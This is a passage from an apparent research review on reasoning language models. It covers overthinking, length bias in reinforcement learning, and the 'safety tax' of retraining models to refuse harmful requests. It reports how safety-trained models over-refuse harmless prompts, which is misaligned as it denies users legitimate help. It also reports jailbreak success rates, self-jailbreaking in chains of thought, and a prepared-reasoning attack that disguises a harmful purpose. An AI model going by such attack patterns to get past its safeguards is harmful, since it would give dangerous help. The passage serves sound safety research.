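Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each attempt from 0 to 10 for these patterns without being told whether the attempt had succeeded. Models with higher scores solved fewer problems. The average score was 3.5 for reasoning models and 2.2 for other models, so the paper's description of a nearly threefold difference is too strong. Some of the link between high scores and failure also follows from how the score is defined, because giving up early raises the score and makes an agent unlikely to finish the task.

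This kind of overthinking is different from writing a lot. Cuadron and colleagues ran OpenAI's o1 with low and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how many reasoning tokens it uses. They report that the overthinking score was 35% higher at low effort, but the averages they list, 2.774 at low effort and 2.426 at high, differ by only 14%. They call the difference statistically significant, but if each average covers the benchmark's 500 tasks once, the difference is about 1.8 standard errors, which is modest evidence. Still, if overthinking were just length, the score should have been clearly higher at high effort.

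More thinking also helped o1 solve the problems. It solved 29.1% of them at high effort, for $1,400, and 21.0% at low effort, for $400. Running it twice at low effort and keeping the attempt with the lower overthinking score solved 27.3% for $800. Three attempts solved 30.3%, slightly more than the high-effort run, and still cost less.

Changing the interface had a larger effect than either method. When o1 at high effort could call tools through a built-in function-calling format instead of plain text, it solved 47.7% of the problems, and its overthinking score fell from 2.43 to 1.05. A smaller gain on another tool-use benchmark suggests that function calling may not explain all of the improvement. DeepSeek-R1 had about the same overthinking score as DeepSeek-V3, so reasoning training doesn't always make an agent deliberate more. Cuadron and colleagues suggest that this may be because R1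 had limited reinforcement learning on software tasks.

### How training lengthens reasoning

The basic reward in RLVR depends only on whether the answer is correct, so it doesn't penalise extra tokens. Suppose a model can solve a problem with 90% accuracy in 1,000 tokens, or add a second check and reach 91% in 3,000 tokens. The expected rewards are 0.90 and 0.91, so training favours the longer method. A penalty of 0.00001 per token would reverse the order, to 0.89 and 0.88. In trace imitation, the model learns the length directly, because the text it imitates includes any unnecessary checks the teacher made.

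GRPO may add a further push towards length. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, traced it to the factor $1/|y_i|$, which averages the update over the tokens of each answer. In the earlier GRPO example, the two wrong answers had 45 and 380 words and the same advantage of −1. Counting each word as a token, the update per token is

$$\frac{-1}{45}\approx-0.022\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{-1}{380}\approx-0.0026$$

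Each token of the long wrong answer therefore gets about an eighth of the penalty, so training discourages long mistakes less than short ones. Among correct answers, training favours short ones, because each of their tokens gets a larger reward. The overall effect depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. It should favour longer answers on hard problems, where most answers are wrong.

Liu and colleagues removed this factor and the division by the standard deviation, and called the result Dr. GRPO. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B with both methods. With standard GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO prevented most of this growth and made wrong answers much shorter, and the model reasoned about as well as with standard GRPO. But under Dr. GRPO responses still grew along with the reward, so the averaging is only part of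 the explanation.

Nohara and colleagues' results support this. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Base without a length penalty, its answers averaged more than 12,000 tokens. Their training method gives every token in a group of answers the same weight, so the bias in GRPO's averaging can't explain that length.

Researchers also disagree about how large the bias is in practice. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that it has little effect in GRPO, because the contributions of right and wrong answers generally balance, but a larger effect in a related method, GSPO. But *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a simpler training method with the same kind of averaging produced longer outputs when it used both right and wrong answers than when it used only right ones.

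### Length penalties and token budgets

The most direct remedy is to include length in the reward. One of the penalties that Nohara and colleagues tested, RLOO-LP, gives a wrong answer 0 and a correct answer

$$R=1-\alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{length}-\text{mean}}{\text{std}}\right)$$

where the mean and standard deviation describe the lengths of correct answers to the same problem, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With $\alpha=0.2$, a correct answer of average length earns 0.90. An answer one standard deviation shorter earns about 0.95, and one that is a standard deviation longer earns about 0.85. A correct answer always earns more than a wrong one.

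A second penalty, ALP, takes the difficulty of the problem into account:

$$R=v-\beta\cdot\text{length}\cdot\max\left(\text{acc},\tfrac{1}{G}\right)$$

$v$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, acc is the model's current success rate on the problem, and $G$ is the number of answers in the group. With $\beta=0.00005$ and 16 answers, a correct answer of 2,000 tokens gets a reward of 0.91 on a problem the model solves 90% of the time and 0.99 on one it solves 10% of the time. The length penalty is therefore smaller on harder problems, where the model may need longer answers.

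Length penalties can give correct answers a negative advantage in GRPO. If a group consists of two correct answers with rewards of 0.95 and 0.85, their advantages are +1 and −1, so the longer one gets the same advantage as a wrong answer in the earlier example. A third method, DRPO, avoids this by giving shorter correct answers more weight while keeping the training signal positive for every correct answer.

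The penalty's effect on accuracy depends on its strength. A moderate penalty improved some of Nohara and colleagues' models, for example on AIME 2024, but stronger penalties made responses shorter than the best length and lowered accuracy. The best strength differed between models and methods, so developers have to search for it. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, a tight cap on response length during training also lowered accuracy.

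Chen and colleagues shortened QwQ-32B-Preview's reasoning without a length term in the reward. They sampled several correct responses from the model, removed redundant solutions while keeping some checking, and trained it to prefer the shorter versions. On MATH-500, the trained model used 48.6% fewer tokens with about the same accuracy.

A token budget needs no training. Pu and colleagues' method, ThoughtTerminator, estimates how hard a question is and sets a deadline. It inserts a reminder of the remaining tokens at least every 250 tokens and forces an answer when the budget runs out. The mean excess fell by 76 to 91%, but the effect on accuracy varied:

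| Model | Mean excess, before → after (tokens) | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 3,698 → 693 | 0.80 → 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B | 11,248 → 1,021 | 0.94 → 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4,262 → 882 | 0.50 → 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 4,001 → 948 | 0.73 → 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 5,755 → 1,148 | 0.92 → 0.80 |

Pu and colleagues say that accuracy increases overall, but the average rose from 0.78 to 0.80 only because the smallest model gained 30 points. Without that model, the average fell from 0.85 to 0.80. The two strongest models lost 14 and 12 points, which suggests that much of the reasoning the budget removed had been useful. The smallest model may have gained because it often failed to reach an answer on its own, and the budget forced it to give one.

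Thinking budgets can also affect how often a model gives harmful answers. The R1 distillations gave fewer of them when Jiang and colleagues shortened the models' thinking.

With adjustable effort, as in o1, the user has to choose a thinking budget before knowing how much thinking the problem needs. A setting that saves money on an easy question may be too low for a software task. The tests of o1, o3 and Claude Opus 4 show that models with such controls could still overthink in 2025, but they don't show whether 2026 models do.

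## The safety tax experiment

A reasoning model that answers harmful requests can be trained to refuse them again. Huang and colleagues tried this on three 32-billion-parameter models. The models mostly became safer but solved fewer mathematics and science problems. The researchers called this trade-off the safety tax.

### Two stages and two datasets

Huang and colleagues assumed that developers make a safe reasoning model by training it first for reasoning and then for safety. They took this order from DeepSeek's report on R1, in which DeepSeek wrote that the safety stage also refined the model's reasoning.

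The researchers skipped the first stage by downloading three finished models: s1.1-32B, LIMO-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They compared each with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, although DeepSeek probably started from a different model. For the second stage, they fine-tuned all of each model's weights in five passes over 1,000 safety examples. This took 10 to 15 minutes for s1.1-32B on eight H200 graphics processors.

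They ran the second stage separately with each of two datasets. They built the first, DirectRefusal, by taking harmful questions and refusals from an existing dataset and putting the same thought before every refusal: "I should not answer this question!" The second was a sample of harmful requests from SafeChain, which Jiang and colleagues had published with their safety tests. Its refusals follow a long chain of thought written by R1-70B. In one example, the user asks for classified information about FBI investigations. The chain of thought covers why someone might want it, the relevant law and the potential harm, and a refusal follows.

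Huang and colleagues counted harmful answers to 1,000 BeaverTails questions and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and the science questions of GPQA. These are the results for s1.1-32B in per cent:

| Model | Harmful answers | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 16.7 | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 |
| s1.1-32B | 60.4 | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 |
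| s1.1-32B + DirectRefusal | 0.8 | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 |
| s1.1-32B + SafeChain | 30.8 | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than the Instruct model, which had no reasoning training. With SafeChain, the model kept most of its reasoning ability but still gave harmful answers almost twice as often as the Instruct model.

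A low rate of harmful answers isn't always better for users. In one example, the researchers asked for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word. The model s1.1-32B found one after more than 700 words of thinking, the SafeChain version wrongly concluded that there wasn't one, and the DirectRefusal version refused. The first two answers were labelled as offensive language, though many people would consider the question harmless.

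### A formal definition

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the tax as the drop in reasoning performance that safety training causes. Let $A_R$ be the reasoning model's average score on a set of harmless reasoning problems, and $A_S$ its average score on the same problems after safety training. The safety tax is

$$\text{tax}=\max(0,\ A_R-A_S)$$

For s1.1-32B, the tax on mean accuracy is 63.40 − 56.31 = 7.09 points with SafeChain and 30.91 points with DirectRefusal.

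Reasoning training caused the earlier rise in harmful answers, so that rise is not part of the tax, which covers only the reasoning ability lost through safety training. The two losses can occur separately. A reasoning model may lose much of its safety and regain it without becoming worse at reasoning, or lose little safety and still become worse at reasoning when its developers add more safety training.

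Because the formula never goes below zero, it can make random variation look like a tax. Suppose safety training has no real effect, but accuracy happens to rise by 5 points on one test and fall by 5 on another. The average change is zero, but the taxes are 0 and 5 points, which average 2.5. Averaging the accuracies before applying the formula is safer, as in the calculation for s1.1-32B.

### Recovery and cost

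The tax alone doesn't show whether the repair was worth it. For that, one can compare the share of the added harm that safety training removed with the share of the reasoning gain that it used up. Let $H$ be the rate of harmful answers and $A$ the accuracy, with subscripts for the instruction-tuned model (I), the reasoning model (R) and the model after safety training (S):

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{H_R-H_S}{H_R-H_I},\qquad \text{cost}=\frac{A_R-A_S}{A_R-A_I}$$

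Reasoning training raised s1.1-32B's rate of harmful answers by 43.7 percentage points and its mean accuracy by 22.64 points. SafeChain lowered the harmful-answer rate by 29.6 points and accuracy by 7.09 points, reversing about 68% of the safety loss and about 31% of the accuracy gain. DirectRefusal reversed 136% of the safety loss and 137% of the accuracy gain, leaving the model safer but less accurate than it was before reasoning training.

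Huang and colleagues tested the other two models only on GPQA. On that test alone, the results are:

| Reasoning model | Safety data | Harmful answers (%) | Recovery | GPQA accuracy (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 60.4 → 0.8 | 136% | 58.59 → 35.35 | 128% |
| s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 60.4 → 30.8 | 68% | 58.59 → 51.52 | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DirectRefusal | 50.7 → 6.3 | 131% | 55.56 → 40.40 | 100% |
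| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | SafeChain | 50.7 → 42.1 | 25% | 55.56 → 54.55 | 7% |
| LIMO-32B | DirectRefusal | 29.5 → 1.2 | 221% | 49.49 → 34.85 | 161% |
| LIMO-32B | SafeChain | 29.5 → 30.5 | −8% | 49.49 → 41.41 | 89% |

For LIMO-32B, SafeChain removed most of the reasoning gain and did not improve safety. The percentages for this model are large partly because reasoning training had changed it less, so each point is a larger share of that change. The percentages for the DeepSeek model are rough because its baseline is probably the wrong one.

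Training on SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by just 1 point. Huang and colleagues suggest that the drop was small because SafeChain and this model both derive from R1, and safety data does less damage when it resembles what the model normally writes. This explanation is plausible, but SafeChain also improved this model's safety much less than it improved that of s1.1-32B.

The losses from SafeChain are also less certain than those from DirectRefusal. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and three of them account for almost half of the 7.09-point drop in s1.1-32B's mean accuracy. If the measurements are treated as independent, this drop is about 1.6 standard errors, as is LIMO-32B's drop on GPQA. The fall on MATH-500, from 91.6% to 87.4%, is slightly more than two standard errors, compared with more than 16 for DirectRefusal. Accuracy fell in every comparison, so SafeChain probably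 did reduce it, but the size of the reduction is unclear.

### Is the tax unavoidable?

Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. They used only supervised fine-tuning, and they acknowledge that reinforcement learning might give a different result.

In theory, safety training doesn't have to make reasoning worse. Sun and colleagues show that the tax from one small safety update is approximately

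$$-\eta\,\langle g_s,g_r\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, and $g_s$ and $g_r$ are the gradients of the safety loss and the reasoning loss. The term in angle brackets is negative when an update that improves safety makes reasoning worse. If it is zero or positive, there is no tax to a first approximation. Whether the two aims conflict therefore depends on the model and the training data.

The training data made a conflict between safety and reasoning likely. All the examples were harmful requests, with no mathematics problems to maintain the model's reasoning and no harmless questions to show when it should answer. Every DirectRefusal example also had the same six-word thought, so the model may have learned to stop thinking in general. That would explain why its accuracy fell below the Instruct model's. Counting its thinking tokens on the mathematics evaluation would test this, as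 would counting the problems it refused.

Jiang and colleagues had earlier reported that SafeChain preserved reasoning ability. They trained R1-7B and R1-8B on the full dataset of 40,000 examples, 55% of which were harmless requests. They went through the data twice instead of five times and used a fifth of the learning rate. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same requests with answers from GPT-3.5, which contained no long chain of thought. The results, in per cent, include two coding tests, HumanEval and LiveCodeBench:

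| Test | R1-7B | With GPT-3.5 answers | With SafeChain | R1-8B | With GPT-3.5 answers | With SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses, StrongReject | 36.4 | 95.2 | 53.4 | 46.6 | 98.1 | 62.3 |
| MATH-500 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 83.6 | 86.6 | 70.0 | 83.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval | 39.0 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 45.1 | 51.2 | 54.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 39.3 | 14.5 | 39.6 | 40.4 | 17.4 | 40.5 |

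The requests were identical, so the differences between the two kinds of training must come from the responses. The short GPT-3.5 answers made the models much safer but badly damaged their performance on LiveCodeBench, much as DirectRefusal did to s1.1-32B. More than half of the requests were harmless, so adding harmless requests isn't enough to prevent this damage if their answers contain no reasoning.

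SafeChain caused little loss here, but it improved safety by only 16 to 17 points on StrongReject. One reason may be how Jiang and colleagues built the dataset. They had R1-70B answer each request five times and kept only the requests for which all five responses were safe. This removed the requests that R1-70B sometimes answered unsafely, which might have been the most useful for training.

### A second test, with over-refusal

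Huang and colleagues didn't report over-refusal in their main results. In, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models*, filled this gap by training five R1 distillations on both of the 1,000-example datasets. They measured harmful answers on six sets of prompts, most of them jailbreaks, and over-refusal on the harmless prompts in XSTest. Reasoning accuracy is the average of three mathematics tests and HumanEval. The table gives percentages before and after training on DirectRefusal:

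| Model | Harmful answers | Over-refusal | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 69.8 → 7.5 | 2.0 → 72.4 | 36.1 → 35.4 |
| R1-7B | 82.2 → 6.8 | 0.0 → 29.2 | 72.6 → 55.8 |
| R1-8B | 83.5 → 10.6 | 0.4 → 18.8 | 58.1 → 54.1 |
| R1-14B | 78.8 → 11.5 | 0.8 → 14.8 | 74.4 → 71.9 |
| R1-32B | 82.5 → 6.7 | 0.0 → 15.6 | 76.0 → 75.7 |

DirectRefusal made every model refuse far more harmless requests. R1-1.5B's reasoning accuracy hardly changed, but the model became nearly useless for questions that merely sound dangerous. A researcher who measured only harmful answers and reasoning accuracy would have concluded that this repair had almost no downside.

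The reasoning loss varied widely. R1-7B lost almost 17 points, mostly because its HumanEval score fell from 77.4% to 31.1%. R1-32B lost only 0.3 points on average, although Huang and colleagues had found a 15-point loss on GPQA with the same model and data. The evaluation by In and colleagues didn't include GPQA, and its average combines a 4.8-point drop on MATH-500 with a coding gain that almost cancelled it. Differences in training settings may also explain some of the gap.

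The SafeChain sample had the opposite weakness. It reduced harmful answers by only 5 to 13 points, though over-refusal stayed below 3% in all five models. Reasoning accuracy dropped by 5.5 points in R1-7B and changed by at most 3 points in the others, where it sometimes improved. *STAR-S* (2026) reports that SafeChain reduced over-refusal on XSTest from 10.4% to 1.2% in a 14-billion-parameter R1 distillation.

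In and colleagues also trained models on the full SafeChain dataset, and their results weaken the claim that this training preserves reasoning. R1-7B's average accuracy fell from 72.6% to 62.0%, while R1-32B's rose from 76.0% to 79.2%. On HumanEval, R1-7B scored 64.6% after training, close to the 63.4% that Jiang and colleagues found. But before training it scored 77.4% in the later study and only 39.0% in the earlier one. The large coding gain in the earlier study may therefore come from an unusually low starting score. One possible cause of that low score is the penalty on repeated text in Jiang and colleagues' coding tests.

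The clearest evidence that the tax is avoidable comes from training on the same data with a different method. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) trained R1 distillations with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters on DirectRefusal. Updating all the weights made the models safer but worse at reasoning, as in the original experiment. Freezing the weights and training only a small addition to them (LoRA) made the models about as safe and preserved most of their reasoning accuracy. So even data with one fixed, short thought doesn't have to cause a large tax. However, the safety tests contained only harmful requests, so the models may still have refused many harmless ones.

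## Methods for restoring safety and what they recover

Xue and Mirzasoleiman reduced the safety tax by training fewer weights. Other researchers have changed the safety examples or the training objective instead. Most of their tests use open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, most often R1-7B.

### Reasoning over written policies

Much of this work follows OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (December 2024). OpenAI used supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning to train models to reason through written safety policies before answering. The aim is for models to work out which rule applies to a request instead of only imitating past refusals.

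Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-1*, object that this approach relies on proprietary data and an expensive training process. They built an open dataset of 1,000 examples on the same principle and used only supervised fine-tuning:

1. They collected about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed duplicates, which left 40,961.
2. GPT-4o sorted the requests into eight categories, such as privacy and self-harm. For each category the researchers wrote a policy with an objective and rules for responding.
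3. DeepSeek-R1 received each request together with the relevant policy and wrote a chain of thought and an answer.
4. GPT-4o scored the results for safety, use of the right rules and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 examples got full marks on all three.
5. The researchers removed examples from over-represented categories and sources until 1,000 remained.

The training prompt contains the request but not the policy, so the model has to learn to recall the rules. These are the results for five R1 distillations. Safety is the average share of safe responses on four tests, and reasoning is average accuracy on five tests, both in per cent:

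| Size | Safety, Instruct model | Safety, R1 distillation | Safety, after STAR-1 | Reasoning, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 81.6 | 35.8 | 90.3 | 44.2 → 43.0 |
| 7B | 80.7 | 45.4 | 93.3 | 60.4 → 57.4 |
| 8B | 85.0 | 55.7 | 94.6 | 56.3 → 55.2 |
| 14B | 86.5 | 64.5 | 95.6 | 70.2 → 68.8 |
| 32B | 88.0 | 68.4 | 96.1 | 74.8 → 76.1 |

Every model ended up safer than the Instruct model of the same size, and reasoning accuracy fell by only 1.1 points on average. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by an average of 3.3 points, or one problem out of 30. GPQA scores rose by about 5 points in two models and fell by 3 to 5.5 points in the other three. A small loss of reasoning accuracy is therefore likely, but the figures for individual models are unreliable.

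Over-refusal is a bigger problem. Two models trained on STAR-1 answered an average of only 68.9% of harmless XSTest prompts. Also training on up to 915 harmless requests, worded like the harmful ones, raised this to 78.1% but lowered the safety average from 94.0% to 90.3%.

Wang, Tu and colleagues also removed the reasoning from the examples and kept the answers. This lowered R1-7B's safety average from 93.3% to 79.2% but raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's from 93.8% to 97.5%. Each model scored higher with examples in the format it normally writes.

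SafeChain was much less effective than STAR-1. Training on 1,000 SafeChain examples brought R1-7B to 67.1%, and training on all 40,000 brought it to only 70.6%. However, R1-7B kept slightly more of its reasoning accuracy than with STAR-1.

SafeChain even made Qwen3-8B less safe, although it started out safer than the R1 distillations. Its refusal rate on AIR-Bench fell from 40% to 29% in *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025), and its share of safe responses on StrongReject fell from 95.2% to 84.6% in *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). R1-70B generated the SafeChain answers, so Qwen3-8B may have learned the behaviour of a less safe model.

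### What the model should think before refusing

Training on safe answers can still teach a model undesirable behaviour. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 answer harmful questions wrapped in jailbreak prompts, and kept only the responses that a safety classifier labelled safe. Training on these responses lowered the average success rate of attacks on R1-7B only from 63.3% to 38.0%.

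The researchers traced much of the problem to a pattern they call weak vacillation, in which the chain of thought rejects the harmful request but is undecided about the harmless-looking parts of the jailbreak, such as an instruction to play a character. The classifier removed most other risky patterns, but the share of examples with weak vacillation rose from 33% to 66%. In a test on R1-7B, removing all the other risky patterns didn't help, but removing weak vacillation as well lowered the attack success rate from 45% to 21%.

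Only 6.6% of the responses contained no risky pattern, so filtering would have wasted most of the data. Instead, the researchers changed how they generated it. They trained four models with each of six kinds of safety data, always using 1,000 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones:

- **Default:** R1 answers with no special instructions.
- **RealSafe:** the prompt tells R1 to consider safety.
- **Improved:** the prompt also tells R1 to refuse at once if a request is harmful, and to make the answer agree with the reasoning.
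- **Short:** GPT-4o writes a brief safety check.
- **Template:** GPT-4o checks the request against eight fixed categories of harm.
- **None:** an empty thinking section comes before a fixed refusal.

The study reports the scores for each model, and these are the averages over all four (R1-7B, R1-8B, Qwen3-14B and R1-32B), in per cent:

| Safety data | Attack success | AIME 2024 | Average of three reasoning tests | Over-refusal |
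|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 58.8 | 60.2 | 64.8 | 2.0 |
| Default | 40.8 | 58.6 | 64.0 | 1.9 |
| RealSafe | 11.5 | 61.9 | 65.1 | 5.5 |
| Improved | 5.7 | 58.1 | 62.7 | 7.5 |
| Short | 6.8 | 60.0 | 63.7 | 6.9 |
| Template | 4.2 | 59.6 | 64.1 | 9.4 |
| None | 31.5 | 56.9 | 56.0 | 4.8 |

The short and template versions worked about as well as the improved one, so a long chain of thought isn't necessary for safety. The safety test used only 50 questions, each in three forms, so the differences among the three versions are too small to rank them.

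Leaving out the thought gave much worse results. R1-7B became no safer. Qwen3-14B became very safe, but its LiveCodeBench score dropped from 63.9% to 25.9%, and R1-32B's MATH-500 score fell from 92.2% to 52.2%. DirectRefusal had caused similar damage, perhaps because its thought, unlike the short checks, was the same for every request.

The over-refusal rates may be too low because the 100 harmless training requests and the separate prompts used to measure over-refusal all came from XSTest.

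### Smaller amounts of safety data

Developers can also add safety data during reasoning training instead of afterwards. Yong and Bach mixed STAR-1 examples into the 1,000 reasoning examples used for s1.1-7B and retrained the model from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With only 50 safety examples, the new model, SAFE-S1.1-7B, refused more than 95% of harmful requests. They report no loss of accuracy on GPQA or MATH-500, but they did not use a harder mathematics test such as AIME.

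About 37% of the model's safe responses still contained self-jailbreaking, which is a weakness because users of an open model can read it.

Fine-tuning on a little safety data after reasoning training can also restore safety, but the model may then answer far fewer harmless prompts. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned s1.1-7B on ten STAR-1 examples. Its average safety rate on three tests rose from 38.3% to 98.2%, but the share of harmless XSTest prompts it answered fell from 100% to 30.2%. When fine-tuned on all 1,000 examples, it answered 49.2%.

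Yong and Bach's main safety tests would not show whether SAFE-S1.1-7B also refuses many harmless requests. The reasoning examples in the mixture may have limited such refusals somewhat, since they gave the model many questions to answer.

Yin and colleagues used the refusal cliff to choose training examples, preferring requests where the probe's refusal score dropped most at the end of the model's reasoning. They report that training on the 1.7% of the safety data chosen this way improved safety about as much as training on all of it. This method targets requests the model was close to refusing but answered anyway, which is nearly the opposite of what SafeChain's filter did. But ten examples were enough to make s1.1-7B refuse, so success with little data doesn't by itself show that the selection rule matters.

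### Rewriting safety data in the model's own words

Most safety data comes from a model other than the one being trained, and its unfamiliar style may cause part of the loss in reasoning ability that follows safety training. Xie and colleagues therefore had s1.1-7B restate each chain of thought and answer in its own words before training it on the rewritten text. They kept the original text when a rewrite was too long or contained comments about the task instead of a restatement.

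The training objective suggests why this should cost less. If the model gives the next token in the example a probability $p$, the loss for that token is $-\log p$. The derivative of this loss with respect to $z$, the raw score the model gives the token, is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z}=p-1$$

For a token with $p=0.9$, the derivative is −0.1, and for one with $p=0.01$ it is −0.99. Training therefore pushes almost ten times as hard on the unlikely token. If that token is unlikely only because another model phrases things differently, much of this push is unrelated to safety. Rewriting reduces that part of the push and keeps the decision to refuse, which the model still has to learn. This is consistent with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that models forget less when training keeps them close to their original outputs.

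Xie and colleagues tested this on DirectRefusal, STAR-1 and R1-ACT, a safety dataset in which each chain of thought follows a fixed structure. Reasoning is the average of four tests and safety the average of three, in per cent:

| Training data | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten | Safety, original text | Safety, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (s1.1-7B) | 57.8 | n/a | 38.3 | n/a |
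| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting helped a great deal with DirectRefusal and R1-ACT but only a little with STAR-1. In every case the model still lost at least 9 points of reasoning accuracy. The original DirectRefusal lowered s1.1-32B's reasoning average from 68.4% to 47.0%, and the rewritten version lowered it to 60.1%.

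In another experiment, Xie and colleagues kept the number of DirectRefusal examples at 600 and increased the share that was rewritten from none to all. Accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%, which is good evidence that rewriting helps. They also report that the more accurate models' answers to MATH-500 problems were more similar to the original model's. This is weaker evidence that distance from the original model causes the loss of accuracy, because a model that can no longer solve the problems will write different answers anyway.

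The reasoning tests also stopped each response after 5,000 tokens. Under this limit, s1.1-32B solved 26.7% of the AIME problems before safety training, compared with 40.0% in Huang and colleagues' test. Some of the measured drop in reasoning accuracy after safety training could come from changes in how often responses reached the limit.

### Reinforcement learning for safety

A model can avoid imitating another model's text altogether by learning from its own answers. Jia and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the harmful requests in STAR-1, without the written answers. A reward model trained on human preferences scored the responses. Because the requests were the same as in STAR-1, the comparison with fine-tuning isolates the effect of the training method fairly well:

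| Model | Training | Refusals on AIR-Bench (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | None | 26 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| R1-7B | STAR-1 fine-tuning | 59 | 46.9 | 47.5 |
| R1-7B | Reinforcement learning | 66 | 49.5 | 49.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 40 | 74.2 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | STAR-1 fine-tuning | 51 | 74.7 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reinforcement learning | 58 | 75.2 | 58.3 |

Reinforcement learning produced more refusals than fine-tuning and no clear loss in reasoning. However, all the training requests were harmful, and Jia and colleagues did not test over-refusal.

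They also propose that fine-tuning harms reasoning by making the model too certain at words such as "wait" and "hmm", where it might otherwise try another approach. On AIME problems, the model's uncertainty at these words fell more after fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning. But the fine-tuned R1-7B scored slightly higher on AIME than the original, so this change did not noticeably harm its reasoning there.

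Self-ReSET includes harmless requests in the reward. Its training set has 1,500 harmful and 1,500 harmless prompts. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the reward is

$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x \text{ is harmful and } y \text{ is safe}\\ 1 & \text{if } x \text{ is harmless and } y \text{ is safe and not a refusal}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A model that refused everything would earn the reward on only half of the prompts. Training then works as follows:

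1. The model responds to a prompt, and a separate safety model reads its chain of thought token by token.
2. If the safety model flags two tokens in a row as unsafe, the method cuts the reasoning at the first flagged token and saves the fragment.
3. Later, the model receives the same prompt with the unsafe fragment already in place and continues from there several times.
4. A verifier gives each final answer a reward of 1 or 0.
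5. The method updates the model from these rewards as in GRPO.

Suppose one of four continuations switches to refusing while the other three give harmful help. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The safe continuation gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and each of the others gets about −0.6. Training therefore makes the model more likely to produce the words it used to switch to refusing.

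The saved fragments are useful because a model often refuses an easy harmful request on every attempt, which provides no training signal. Results are more likely to be mixed when the model starts from reasoning that has already gone wrong. The method also discards old fragments so that the model trains on recent mistakes.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compared Self-ReSET with two kinds of safety data and two other forms of reinforcement learning. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, uses the same reward without saved fragments. RECAP starts some responses from unsafe reasoning prepared in advance. The table averages their results for R1-7B, R1-8B and Qwen3-8B, in per cent:

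| Training | Unsafe, WildJailbreak | Unsafe, Fortress | Over-refusal | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 51.2 | 4.5 | 52.1 |
| SafeChain | 36.5 | 44.4 | 0.1 | 41.0 |
| STAR-1 | 22.0 | 28.5 | 17.9 | 47.4 |
| DAPO | 19.6 | 32.2 | 5.0 | 52.2 |
| RECAP | 17.3 | 28.8 | 5.1 | 52.6 |
| Self-ReSET | 6.3 | 17.6 | 2.9 | 54.1 |

All three forms of reinforcement learning kept the AIME score at its original level, even though the safety prompts used for training contained no mathematics problems. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' results.

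The safety advantage of the models trained with reinforcement learning is less general. Some of their training prompts came from WildJailbreak, which makes that test easier for them. On Fortress, a separate set of adversarial prompts, STAR-1 did about as well as RECAP and slightly better than DAPO. Only Self-ReSET was clearly safer than STAR-1. The lower over-refusal of the reinforcement learning models may come partly from the harmless prompts in their training set, which STAR-1 lacks.

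Self-ReSET also left a large weakness. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues gave the trained models prepared reasoning that gradually disguised the harmful purpose, R1-7B answered safely 23.5% of the time and R1-8B 37%, compared with 0% for both models without Self-ReSET training.

### Removing the conflict between safety and reasoning updates

Sun and colleagues address the tax more directly in SAVeR². When the safety gradient $g_s$ conflicts with the reasoning gradient $g_r$, SAVeR² removes the conflicting part:

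$$\tilde g_s=g_s-\frac{\min(0,\langle g_s,g_r\rangle)}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r$$

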